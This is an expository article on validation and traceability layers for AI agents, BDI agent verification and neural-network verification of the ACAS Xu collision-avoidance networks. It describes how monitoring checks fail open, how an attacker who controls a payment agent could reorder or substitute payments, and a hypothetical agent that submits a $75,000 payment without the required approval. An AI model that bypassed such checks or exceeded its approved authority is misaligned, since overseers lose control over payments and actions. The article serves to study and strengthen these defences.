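# Validation and Traceability Layers in AI Decision Pipelines: Checking and Recording Intentions Before Action

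## What validation and traceability layers do

Validation and traceability layers are ordinary software that engineers put around an AI system whose outputs have effects in the world. The validation layer examines each action the system proposes and lets it run, blocks it or sends it to a person. The traceability layer records what the system proposed, what the checks decided and what happened next. Most current work on these layers concerns agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions, usually by calling software tools. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a payment function with a payee and an amount. A decision pipeline is the whole chain from the input, through the model's proposal, to the effect.

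The idea is older than language models. Computer security has long used reference monitors, components that programs must go through to reach a protected resource. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls, adopts the classic criteria: the monitor runs on every access, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. In agents, a language model now handles part of the program's own logic. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, traced the outputs of 496 model calls in the source code of 40 popular open-source agent systems. About 48% of the outputs steered the program or ran as code, and 73% of those never reached a person, so only software could stop a bad one.

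### One invoice, step by step

*Provable Authority* (2026) and its companion *Provable Compliance* (2026) set out a vendor's protocol for payments made by AI agents. They follow an example in which a company lets an agent handle its cloud-computing bills. The example is hypothetical, not drawn from a trial, but it shows the order of the steps clearly.

Before any invoice arrives, Jane, who has the authority to delegate, issues a digital grant that allows the agent to make approved cloud-service payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a month. An established vendor then sends an invoice for $3,800. The model reads it and proposes a payment in a fixed format that software can check. No money has moved, and the agent could not move any, because it has no access to the bank account and its permission to review and propose does not include authority to pay.

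The proposal goes to a validation checkpoint, where software allows an action, blocks it or refers it to a reviewer before it runs. Rules compare the proposal with Jane's grant and with the current evidence. The checkpoint allows the payment, so the system reserves the sum against the limits and records the decision. A separate component, the adapter, makes the payment. It first recomputes the proposal's digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact content. If someone had changed the payee after the check, the digest would be different. The adapter then uses up a single-use authorisation and submits the instruction, and the system records submission, acknowledgement, settlement and reconciliation.

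When the agent next proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor, the checkpoint sends the proposal to Jane. Her approval covers only that payment and doesn't change the agent's standing limits.

A validation layer depends mainly on keeping the proposal of an action separate from its execution. An agent that held the bank password could pay without asking, which would make the checkpoint only advisory. Weng and colleagues found a similar problem in Skyvern, a browser agent, where a policy engine denied a click in every test run but the code that performed the click never read the verdict. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) argues that where the separation holds, the guarantee depends on the enforcing software rather than on the model being correct.

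That guarantee is limited. *ActWithin* (2026), a design for batches of delegated payments, assumes that an attacker completely controls the agent. The attacker still cannot forge the payer's signature, alter a signed payment or change the trusted accounts, but can reorder payments, leave some out, or submit a valid one that belongs to another plan. The executing component cannot determine from automatic signature and quota checks which revision of the batch the business had settled on, so a payment can pass these checks and still be wrong.

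### Logs, traces and provenance

A log is a list of events with their times. A trace is the ordered record of one run, with its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls, results and approvals. Provenance adds links, so a reader can follow the payment back to the invoice, the grant and the steps between. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, defines nine kinds of link. The scheme's most useful distinction is between what influenced an action and what justified it.

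A case from *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, shows the difference. An agent has prepared a $75,000 payment. Company policy requires additional approval above $50,000 and nobody has given it, but the agent's memory shows that the firm has paid this vendor before. The original case ends with a correct refusal, but suppose the agent submits the payment, relying on that memory. In the survey's terms, the agent's software supplied the memory to the reasoning step, which is a "use" link. If the agent would have held back without the memory, the memory also "triggered" the submission. The submission needed an approval to be justified, and an earlier payment is not evidence of one, so there is no "support" link. The graph then shows an action with a cause but no justification, which an auditor would want to find.

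These links are established in different ways. The software that runs the agent can log "use" directly. To establish that an input made a difference, someone usually has to remove or change it and rerun the step. Support is a judgement about content, which a person or a model has to make against an agreed standard. Wang and colleagues conclude, counterintuitively, that a firm that wants auditable agents should keep its logging at the level of steps and spend its money on the means to replay runs and a protocol for judging support, because finer logging establishes neither of the other two links. Their argument is conceptual and not backed by an experiment, though it is hard to see how more detailed logs could show what would have happened if an input had been different.

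Recording can leave an agent's behavior nearly unchanged. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) compares matched runs with and without a recorder that the agent could not see. The event traces were identical in 99.86% of cases, and the task success rate did not change.

*CATP* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions on a local machine. The system saves each decision before it releases the action, and blocks the action if it cannot save the entry. It also issues a signed receipt with a fingerprint of the policy in force, so later edits to the policy file cannot change the receipt's record of which policy applied. The receipt does not prove that the machine recorded events truthfully or in the order they happened. A tamper-evident log, which makes later changes to a record detectable, likewise cannot show whether an entry was true when the machine wrote it.

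### Three senses of intent

"The agent's intent" can mean at least three things, and they are different kinds of evidence.

Authorised intent, such as Jane's grant, is what the user or operator asked for and permits. It exists before the action and outside the model, and anyone can check its terms and who issued it. It is good evidence of permission but no evidence of what the agent is trying to do. It also usually permits more than the person wanted, so the wrong revision of a payment batch can pass a check against it.

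Declared intent is the agent's own testimony about what it is about to do and why, for example that it is paying September's hosting bill. Wang and colleagues rank an agent's reports about itself as the weakest kind of record. They include chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, because the model produces that text and it is not a direct observation of the computation behind the action. A declaration is still useful for catching mismatches. If the agent declares a hosting bill and the tool call names a different payee, the discrepancy is worth acting on. A match provides much less assurance, because the same model wrote both the declaration and the call.

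Inferred intent is what an observer concludes an agent is trying to do, based on the agent's reasoning, behaviour or internal states. For example, three consecutive payments of $4,900 to one new account might mean that the agent is splitting a large sum to stay under a payment limit, or they might be for three separate bills. The inference is a hypothesis with an error rate, and the observer, which may be another model, has to test it.

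The distinction now appears in standards work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, opened a consultation on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, one question is how organisations can ensure that agents log both actions and intent in tamper-proof, verifiable ways. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the related aim of tracing an action back to the human who delegated the permission. This second aim concerns authorised intent and looks achievable with signatures and careful records. Organisations can also log declared intent securely, but the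 log shows only what the agent stated, not whether it was true.

### Rules, judges and what happens when a check breaks

A checkpoint can apply a fixed rule, such as "amount at most $5,000 and payee on the approved list", or ask another model for a judgement. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can rerun it on old records. The policies a checkpoint can enforce with fixed rules depend on what it keeps track of. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a general version of this. Given fixed tests of individual events, a deterministic gate can enforce exactly those safety policies whose acceptable histories its memory can recognise. For example, six payments of $4,500 all pass the $5,000 rule but total $27,000, so a gate that keeps no running total cannot enforce Jane's monthly limit.

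No rule of that kind can settle whether an invoice is genuine. A model acting as judge can score the invoice, but the operator has to choose the score at which the checkpoint blocks the payment. A stricter threshold lets fewer bad payments through but stops more good ones.

A validation layer can do more than approve or reject an action. The rule-based guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' failures, can pass a tool call, block it, or return corrective feedback so that the agent tries again. Once the agent has used up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends the full history to a person.

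Any check can also break. The judge may time out or return something the program cannot read. A check that fails closed then blocks the action, while one that fails open lets it through. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists failing open as a design flaw and gives the usual motive as keeping things working and support costs down. That motive is understandable, because if the payment checkpoint fails closed during an outage, no invoices get paid.

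Developers can easily build a check that fails open by accident. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional safety check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy. Weng and colleagues found that the code returned "allow" when the model's reply was empty, when the program could not parse the reply, and when the request failed. Five of the six paths through the function ended in permission. Two later guards would have failed closed on an error, but the check had already turned the error into an ordinary approval. STORM, a research-writing system, asked a model whether a topic was appropriate and looked only for a reply starting with "No", so a lower-case "no" counted as a yes. The study counted 146 instances of fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 systems.

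### Why most alarms are false

Even a check that works as designed can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Take 10,000 proposed actions, of which 10 are harmful. The check has a miss rate of 5%, meaning that it lets through 5% of the unacceptable actions, and a false alarm rate of 2%, meaning that it wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones. On average:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
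|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Acceptable actions | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| All actions | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of about 209 alarms are real, or 4.5%. In general, if *h* is the share of harmful actions, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*].

When *h* is small, the share depends mostly on *f*. A check that missed nothing would raise the share only to 4.8%, but cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to about half.

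Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits it and finds that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates on the order of one in a hundred, with a rare exception near one in a thousand, so the 2% in the example is not pessimistic. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which covers attackers' malicious commands, recommends accepting the false alarms and having analysts sift them, because a lower alarm rate risks more misses. That is reasonable when alarms don't delay anything, but at a checkpoint each false alarm delays a legitimate payment, and somebody has to clear about 21 of them for every real one.

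The table also assumes that the check doesn't affect what the agent proposes. Ray points out that blocking changes what an agent proposes next, so error rates measured on recorded runs may not hold once the check is live. One clear example is an agent that gets feedback and tries again.

### What an auditor can read

A code-level audit examines source code, configuration and tests to establish what a system will do. It suits the checkpoint well because an auditor can find the line that compares the amount with $5,000, follow each path on which an error might skip it, and test a payment of $5,000.01. The main difficulty is finding missing checks, since they leave no line to read. Weng and colleagues had AI agents work out, from a description without code, which constraints each model call needed, while other agents extracted what the code enforced. Human reviewers checked the results. Although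 82% of the call sites had code checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met every constraint they needed, so counting checks is a poor way to audit them. The 5.3% figure overstates the danger, since the study's own screening found no exploitable threat in 83% of the gaps.

The model that proposes the payment is a learned component, so its behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than rules written by a programmer. Its source code loads those parameters and does arithmetic with them, and the same code may propose different payments if the parameters change. Researchers have proved properties of some neural networks, but they did so by analysing the parameters, which reading the surrounding program cannot replace. Testing helps, but it covers only a sample of the model's behaviour. Weng and colleagues tried to exploit 60 weaknesses they had found, and 22 never triggered.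 In 15 of those cases, the model refused to produce the harmful value or a safety mechanism in its hosting service blocked it. A replacement model may produce that value, and an auditor comparing the agent's code before and after the switch would see no change.

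## Agents whose intentions are written in their program

Long before language models, researchers had built agents whose plans an auditor could read. The program of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps separate stores for beliefs (what the agent takes to be true), desires (what it should achieve) and intentions (what it has committed to doing). These terms are labels for data. A BDI agent "believes" that a runway is clear when its belief store contains or implies that statement. Its intentions are stored in memory before it acts, so other software can inspect them. Because programmers write the rules that connect the stores, researchers can prove things about the agent's decisions from the program itself.

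### Intention as commitment

The design takes its idea of intention from philosophy. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Michael Bratman rejected the common view that an intention is just a certain combination of desires and beliefs, because people plan. They decide in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive, and the plan then guides their later conduct and lets other people coordinate with them. Desires can conflict without being irrational. Bratman could want to play basketball and also want to finish his paper the same day, knowing he couldn't do both. But it would be irrational for him to intend both, because no plan consistent with his beliefs could include them.

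Intentions also last. In Bratman's later theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarises it, an intention controls conduct, and people tend to keep it without reconsidering and use it as a starting point for working out how to carry it out. Most plans are partial, and people fill in the details as the time approaches. The entry also records the worry that someone who resists reconsidering may fail to notice that the moral reasons have changed.

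In another case from the entry, a worker pumps water into a house's cistern for pay and carries on after realising that the water is poisoned. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, but he intends only to pump water. A check of his intentions alone would find nothing wrong.

### The execution cycle

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) turned the theory into a working architecture. Its main example was air traffic management, where conditions change while the computer is still calculating. A system that recomputed the best landing sequence after every shift in the wind could spend its time computing instead of acting, while one that always finished what it had started would sometimes carry out a plan that no longer made sense. The architecture stores the current choice as an intention, so the system can keep to it until something important changes.

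The interpreter has the three stores and a queue of events. Suppose that an aircraft due to land at 19:00 is running late. Each cycle then goes as follows:

1. The option generator reads the queue and returns the possible responses, such as asking the pilot to change speed or shortening the flight path.
2. A deliberation step selects from these options.
3. The interpreter adds the selection to the intention store.
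4. If an intention calls for an action now, the agent executes it.
5. The interpreter adds any new outside events to the queue.
6. It removes the desires and intentions that the agent has fulfilled.
7. It removes those that have become impossible.

A validation checkpoint could sit between steps 3 and 4, after the agent has committed itself but before it acts. In the practical version of the system, a plan has a triggering event, a precondition and a body made up of actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of these plans. The agent finds a plan for each subgoal as it goes along, so an intention can be partial, like the plans Bratman described. The store therefore contains the goal and the chosen method but may not contain every later action, so the checkpoint would have to run again on each cycle.

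Designers also choose how readily the agent drops a commitment. A blindly committed agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent lets new beliefs overturn a commitment, and an open-minded one lets new desires do so as well. Rao and Georgeff made their landing sequencer single-minded. It kept to a sequence until it believed that every aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not make it drop the sequence. The full system ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once and was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995 with live radar data.

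### How a model checker explores the agent's choices

A person can read an agent's program and still not foresee what it will do, because events can arrive in more orders than a person can follow. Model checking automatically tests a logical statement against every possible run of a system. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies it to BDI agents in a rescue robot, a group of satellites and a car's cruise control. The tool it uses, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), checks the program the agent will run rather than a simplified model, which could differ from the real code.

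The cruise-control agent has the goal of driving at the speed limit. Separate software, called an abstraction engine, turns measurements into beliefs that are either present or absent. The four beliefs are that the car is a safe distance from the one in front ("safe"), that it is at the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating, and that the driver is braking. Two plans can make the car accelerate. Each has a guard, a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan, and both guards require the belief "safe".

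To check the agent, the researchers first read the abstraction engine's code to list every belief that could reach the decision-maker. They then replaced the outside world with a small program that supplies a random selection from the list each time the agent acts. With four beliefs there are up to 16 selections. At each random choice, the checker saves the program's state, follows one selection, then comes back and follows the next, until it has covered them all. The researchers did not try to keep the selections realistic, so the checker also explored cases in which the driver was braking and accelerating at once, as a broken sensor might report.

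Along every branch, the checker tested this property:

□(**A** accelerate → **B** safe)

The box means "at all times", **A** means that the agent has just taken the action, and **B** means that the agent believes the statement. In words, whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. The property held. Dennis and colleagues similarly proved that a version that changes lanes moves left or right only if it believes the move is safe.

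The same logic has an operator for intention, under which an agent intends *f* if *f* is one of its goals and it has selected a plan that can achieve *f*. This is close to Bratman's account, since intending a result requires a commitment to some means as well as wanting the result. For the rescue robots, the checker established that if the lifting robot believes there is a human at some position, it eventually either intends to free the human or believes that the human is free.

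Dennis and colleagues reported how many states and how much time the satellite checks required. When no thruster could fail, and assuming that planning and the execution of plans succeed, showing that a satellite would eventually believe it was holding its position took 33 states and 10 seconds on a laptop. When all three thrusters could fail, the check took 16,609 states and 1 hour, 18 minutes and 42 seconds, and it showed only that the satellite would eventually believe either that it was in position or that it had a broken thruster. A stronger property about recovering from a failure was too large to check for all three thrusters, so the researchers checked it for one. They described the technique as very slow and said this was their most urgent problem.

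The checker found real mistakes in the satellite software, which had already been through simulation and physical tests with deliberately introduced faults. The program didn't handle some sequences of events, such as a thruster breaking again after the agent had repaired it, or news of a broken thruster arriving after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre. The researchers wrote extra plans to cover them.

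### Choosing the least bad landing

Members of the same group later applied the method to unmanned aircraft that might have only bad options. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the resulting system, Ethan. In an emergency, a planner sends the agent several candidate plans, each labeled with the ethical principles it would violate, and the agent chooses among them.

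The choice follows an ethical policy, which *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) restates formally as a pair ⟨E, ≥⟩. E is a finite set of principles, each naming something the agent considers unethical to cause or allow. The relation ≥ ranks them by seriousness and permits ties. For example, landing in a field with overhead power lines risks damaging critical infrastructure. The researchers ran the model checker over every combination of available plans and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. The general property was that the agent selects a plan that violates a principle only when every other option is worse.

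Ethan partly solves the problem of the poisoned water. Each plan lists its expected harms, so the agent must consider them even when its goal seems harmless. But the planner supplies the lists, and the proof assumes they are correct. If the planner fails to notice people in the supposedly empty field, the agent will follow its ranking correctly and still choose the wrong landing. The proof also doesn't establish that the ranking is good, only that the agent obeys it.

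### What the proof covers

Dennis and colleagues prove statements of the form □**B**¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. An engineer would like to prove □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, but they say openly that their guarantees are about the system's decisions, "not about its external effects". They restricted the guarantees with good reason, because the effects depend on weather, machinery and other people, and any model of those would contain assumptions that a reader of the final proof might never see.

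The narrower statement requires the researchers to write out their assumptions. They used the checker to show that if a search-and-rescue robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square of a three-by-three grid. To conclude that the robot will actually find the human, they added three assumptions: the sensors are correct, the motors work, and the human stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption because the robot and the human might keep missing each other. The satellite proofs are similarly limited. They cover only the messages that the known satellites can send, and Dennis and colleagues excluded corrupted messages and malicious agents.

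For the car, everything depends on whether "safe" is true. In the 2013 work, a program calculated it from the positions and speeds of simulated cars. Suppose instead that a neural network, a learned component, estimates the gap from a camera image. The car is travelling at 30 metres a second, and the vehicle in front is 15 metres away. Low sun washes out part of the image, and the network reports 80 metres. The rest of the software then does exactly what its programmers intended:

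- The distance calculation receives 80 metres and finds the gap safe.
- The abstraction engine adds "safe" to the agent's beliefs.
- The agent is below the speed limit and the driver is touching neither pedal, so the guard on its plan holds.
- The agent accelerates, although it would cover the real gap in half a second.

The verified property holds throughout, since the agent believed that it was safe when it accelerated. The checker tries every combination of beliefs, accurate or not, so it had already examined this sequence and approved it. The agent's code contains no error, and checking it further would not reveal the danger.

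Dennis and colleagues expected that sensors would rarely come with a firm guarantee, so they proposed adding probabilities. A future theorem might show that if sensor data are correct 98% of the time and actions succeed 98% of the time, the agent avoids states it believes to be bad 97% of the time. This would be more useful for a sensor that fails at random than for a learned component whose mistakes cluster, since a network that misreads one image in low sun is likely to misread the next hundred too. Proving properties of the network itself is a separate task.

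### A flight recorder for robots

If a proof can't rule out a false belief, investigators need a way to find one afterwards. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offers a draft open standard for one. The box is a device or piece of software that securely records what the robot sensed, what it decided and what its motors did, so that people can investigate accidents and near misses.

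*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes the design in more detail. The records carry dates and times, and the recorder should be rugged enough to survive an accident. Storage is limited, so new records overwrite old ones. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. For Pepper, a social robot, the recorder would also store the robot's position and, at regular intervals, the state of its internet connection.

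*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the box must record the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator can "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is a reasonable hope for a BDI agent. In the car example, a record of the beliefs would show that "safe" was present when the car accelerated, so the decision-maker was not at fault. The camera image from the same moment would show a vehicle 15 metres ahead, and the investigator would know to examine the network. The investigator needs both records, because the beliefs alone would make the acceleration look justified, and the images and motor commands alone would not show whether the car had misjudged the distance or ignored it.

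The hope is weaker for the network. A recorder can store the input image, the 80-metre estimate and every intermediate number, but none of these is a reason in the way that a belief or a guard is. Thirty seconds of data might also be too little to show that the network had been misjudging distances since the sun got low.

### Adding a language model

Engineers are still building verified BDI agents. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) uses one for a robot's executive decisions because AJPF can check the program in advance, without slowing the robot down. The design follows a recommendation in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) to give such decisions to symbolic components so that their choices can be verified.

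Other recent work combines BDI structures with language models. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on what the language model does, because the checker must be able to explore every run of the program.

A language model is safest at the edge of the agent, where it only translates a person's sentences into beliefs from a fixed list. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) cites a system called ChatBDI with the subtitle "Think BDI, talk LLM". If the list is fixed, the checker can try every belief on it, as it did with the sensors, so the proof about decisions still holds. A mistranslation would give the agent a false belief, and the proof offers no more protection against that than against the misread camera image.

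*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which developers write plans in a restricted form of English. A language-inference model decides whether a plan's condition, or guard, follows from the agent's beliefs. People can still read the plans, but whether a guard holds now depends on the model's judgement instead of a fixed rule. Suppose that the cruise control's guard is "it is safe to accelerate" and the agent believes that "the car in front is 15 metres away". The model might wrongly accept that the guard follows. A checker could allow for this by exploring both answers, but on the branch where the model accepts the guard, the agent accelerates the car without believing that it is safe, so the original property fails. The most anyone could still prove is that the car accelerates only when the model accepts the guard, which is only as reliable a safeguard as the model's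 judgement.

In the social simulation of *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), a language model makes the whole decision. The paper expresses the process as *Act* ← BDI(*f*, *B*, *D*, *I*, *S*, *M*), where *f* is the language model, *B*, *D* and *I* are belief, desire and intention, *S* is the agent's social circumstances, and *M* is its memory. This resembles Rao and Georgeff's architecture, but it has no written guards for a checker to explore. The intention is text from the model and therefore a form of declared intent. The method may be a good way to simulate people deciding whether to adopt a new technology, which is one of the paper's uses for it, but it provides none of the assurance that the name BDI might suggest.

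A language model could also write plans for a verified agent to carry out. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues suggested a similar approach, in which an agent might learn new plans and check whether each one broke its safety constraints before using it. If the model wrote its plan in a BDI language and AJPF approved it, the guarantee would cover that plan just as it covers a human programmer's. But checking a plan can take a long time. Faster computers help, but each additional belief that can be present or absent may double the combinations to explore. The delay is tolerable for a satellite whose operators can prepare its plans weeks ahead, but much less so for an assistant that needs a new plan for every request.

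## A neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions

The proof about the cruise-control agent's decisions didn't cover the neural network that might estimate the gap to the car in front. Researchers can also prove some things about neural networks, and one of their main test cases is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses measurements of its own aircraft and a nearby intruder to issue one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3.

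Engineers first developed ACAS Xu as a large lookup table that maps measurements to advisories. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analysed an early prototype of 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes as input the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It gives each advisory a score, and the program issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network is tiny by current standards, with 300 units in six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters.

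### Tracing requirements to code and tests

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a standard for developing airborne software. Under it, developers write high-level requirements, refine them into requirements detailed enough to program from, write the code, and derive tests from the requirements. They also record the links between these items, so an auditor can trace a requirement to its code and tests, or a line of code back to its requirement. The auditor can then find requirements that no code implements, as well as code that serves no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

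The standard requires more evidence where a failure would be worse. For the most critical software, developers must show that their tests ran every statement, took every branch, and confirmed that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

This works well for a rule that a programmer wrote, such as the $5,000 payment limit. Suppose the system must never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and approaching. In ordinary code, this would be an "if" statement that the auditor could find and test in the same way.

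In a network, the same requirement has no line of its own. The program repeats one calculation for every layer:

*V*ᵢ = ReLU(*W*ᵢ*V*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ)

Here *V*ᵢ is the list of values in layer *i*, and *W*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are parameters fitted in training. The function ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*) replaces negative numbers with zero. The output layer does not apply it. The calculation takes a few dozen lines of code, and each line traces to a requirement to calculate the network's output correctly. A single test encounter runs every line. Some of the 300 units will normally have positive values before ReLU and others negative, so the same test also takes both branches of the maximum. The coverage report then shows 100%, although the auditor has learned the advisory for only one encounter.

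If someone swapped in the parameters of a network trained to turn towards intruders, the source code and the coverage report would stay the same. Reviewing the parameters one at a time wouldn't help either. A reviewer can check an entry in the lookup table against the calculation that produced it, but a single parameter has no correct value of its own, because it affects the scores in many encounters.

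A code-level audit is still necessary. It can establish that the program:

- selects the right one of the 45 networks;
- supplies distances in feet and angles in radians, as the networks expect;
- picks the lowest score and not the highest;
- loads the approved parameter file, which it can confirm with a digest.

A mistake in any of these could cause a collision even if the parameters were perfect, and analysing the parameters would not reveal it.

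Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues thought such testing was not enough for the networks, whose inputs are continuous, because a wrong advisory could always lie between two tested points.

### Why the number of cases can double

To prove something about every input in a range, a verifier has to reason about the range as a whole. The difficulty shows up in a network with only two ReLU units:

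*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), with *x* between 0 and 2.

Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value each part can take. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2. Since *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The method therefore places the difference between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, so it cannot rule out a violation.

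These bounds are valid but too wide. A value of 2 would require *x* to be 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second, although it is the same *x*. The verifier can avoid the mistake by splitting the range at *x* = 1, where the second unit switches on:

- When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which lies between 0 and 1.
- When *x* is between 1 and 2, both units are on, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

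The true range is 0 to 1, and the requirement holds.

The split works because each case contains only straight-line formulas, which are easy to solve exactly. But each additional unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these combinations never occur. In the example, the first unit is never off except at the boundary, so one split was enough. Still, Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case.

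Their algorithm, Reluplex, delays splitting for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear constraints. Reluplex treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only after five repairs to that unit have failed to settle it. It also narrows the range of each variable as it runs, which often fixes a unit as on or off without a split. The researchers often found that only about 10% of the units needed splitting.

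### Ten properties of the collision networks

A property in this work has two parts: a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet everywhere in it. The requirement about an approaching intruder becomes the following, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800.
- The intruder's direction is within 0.06 of straight ahead.
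- Its heading is at least 3.10 from the aircraft's own, which is almost directly opposite.
- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 and the intruder's at least 960.
- In every such case, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input and see the failure. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for the whole region. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four on many networks and the others on one network each.

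| | Property, in outline | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 held, 4 unfinished | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never scores worst | 36 | 1 held, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All held | 7.8 |
| 4 | Slower intruder close ahead, moving away: never "clear" | 42 | All held | 3.5 |
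| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away: "clear" | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away: "clear" | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

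The hours are totals for the checks that finished. Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a violation and 5 without an answer. The computing took about ten days in total.

The violation of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found an encounter in which the network's advisory disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of the same discrepancy, and the researchers said that retraining would address it. The 35 violations of property 2 arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The researchers reported that this was later judged acceptable, which means that the written property was stricter than the system needed. A verifier can only show that the network and the property disagree, so someone who understands the system has to decide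 which is wrong.

The researchers also tested whether small changes to an encounter could change the advisory. Larger ranges of change took much longer to check. For one encounter, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01 and about four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

The ten properties cover only part of what the networks do, so a network could satisfy all ten and still issue a bad advisory in a situation they do not cover. The properties also do not establish that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed. The researchers measured the rounding error and corrected it when it grew, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a sound result.

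### What verifiers can handle now

Newer tools have since surpassed Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools that the organisers ran on standard sets of problems. One set consists of 186 checks of the ten ACAS Xu properties, the first four of which are now checked on all 45 networks. Three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them. The improvement comes partly from graphics processors and partly from better methods.

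The leading tools still split cases, but they start with better bounds. They bound each unit's output between straight lines that depend on the input, which preserves some of the connection that plain intervals lose. In the two-unit example, ReLU(*x* − 1) never falls below the line *x* − 1 or rises above the line *x*/2. So *y* is at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 and at least *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2, which is never negative. This gives the true range of 0 to 1 without splitting.

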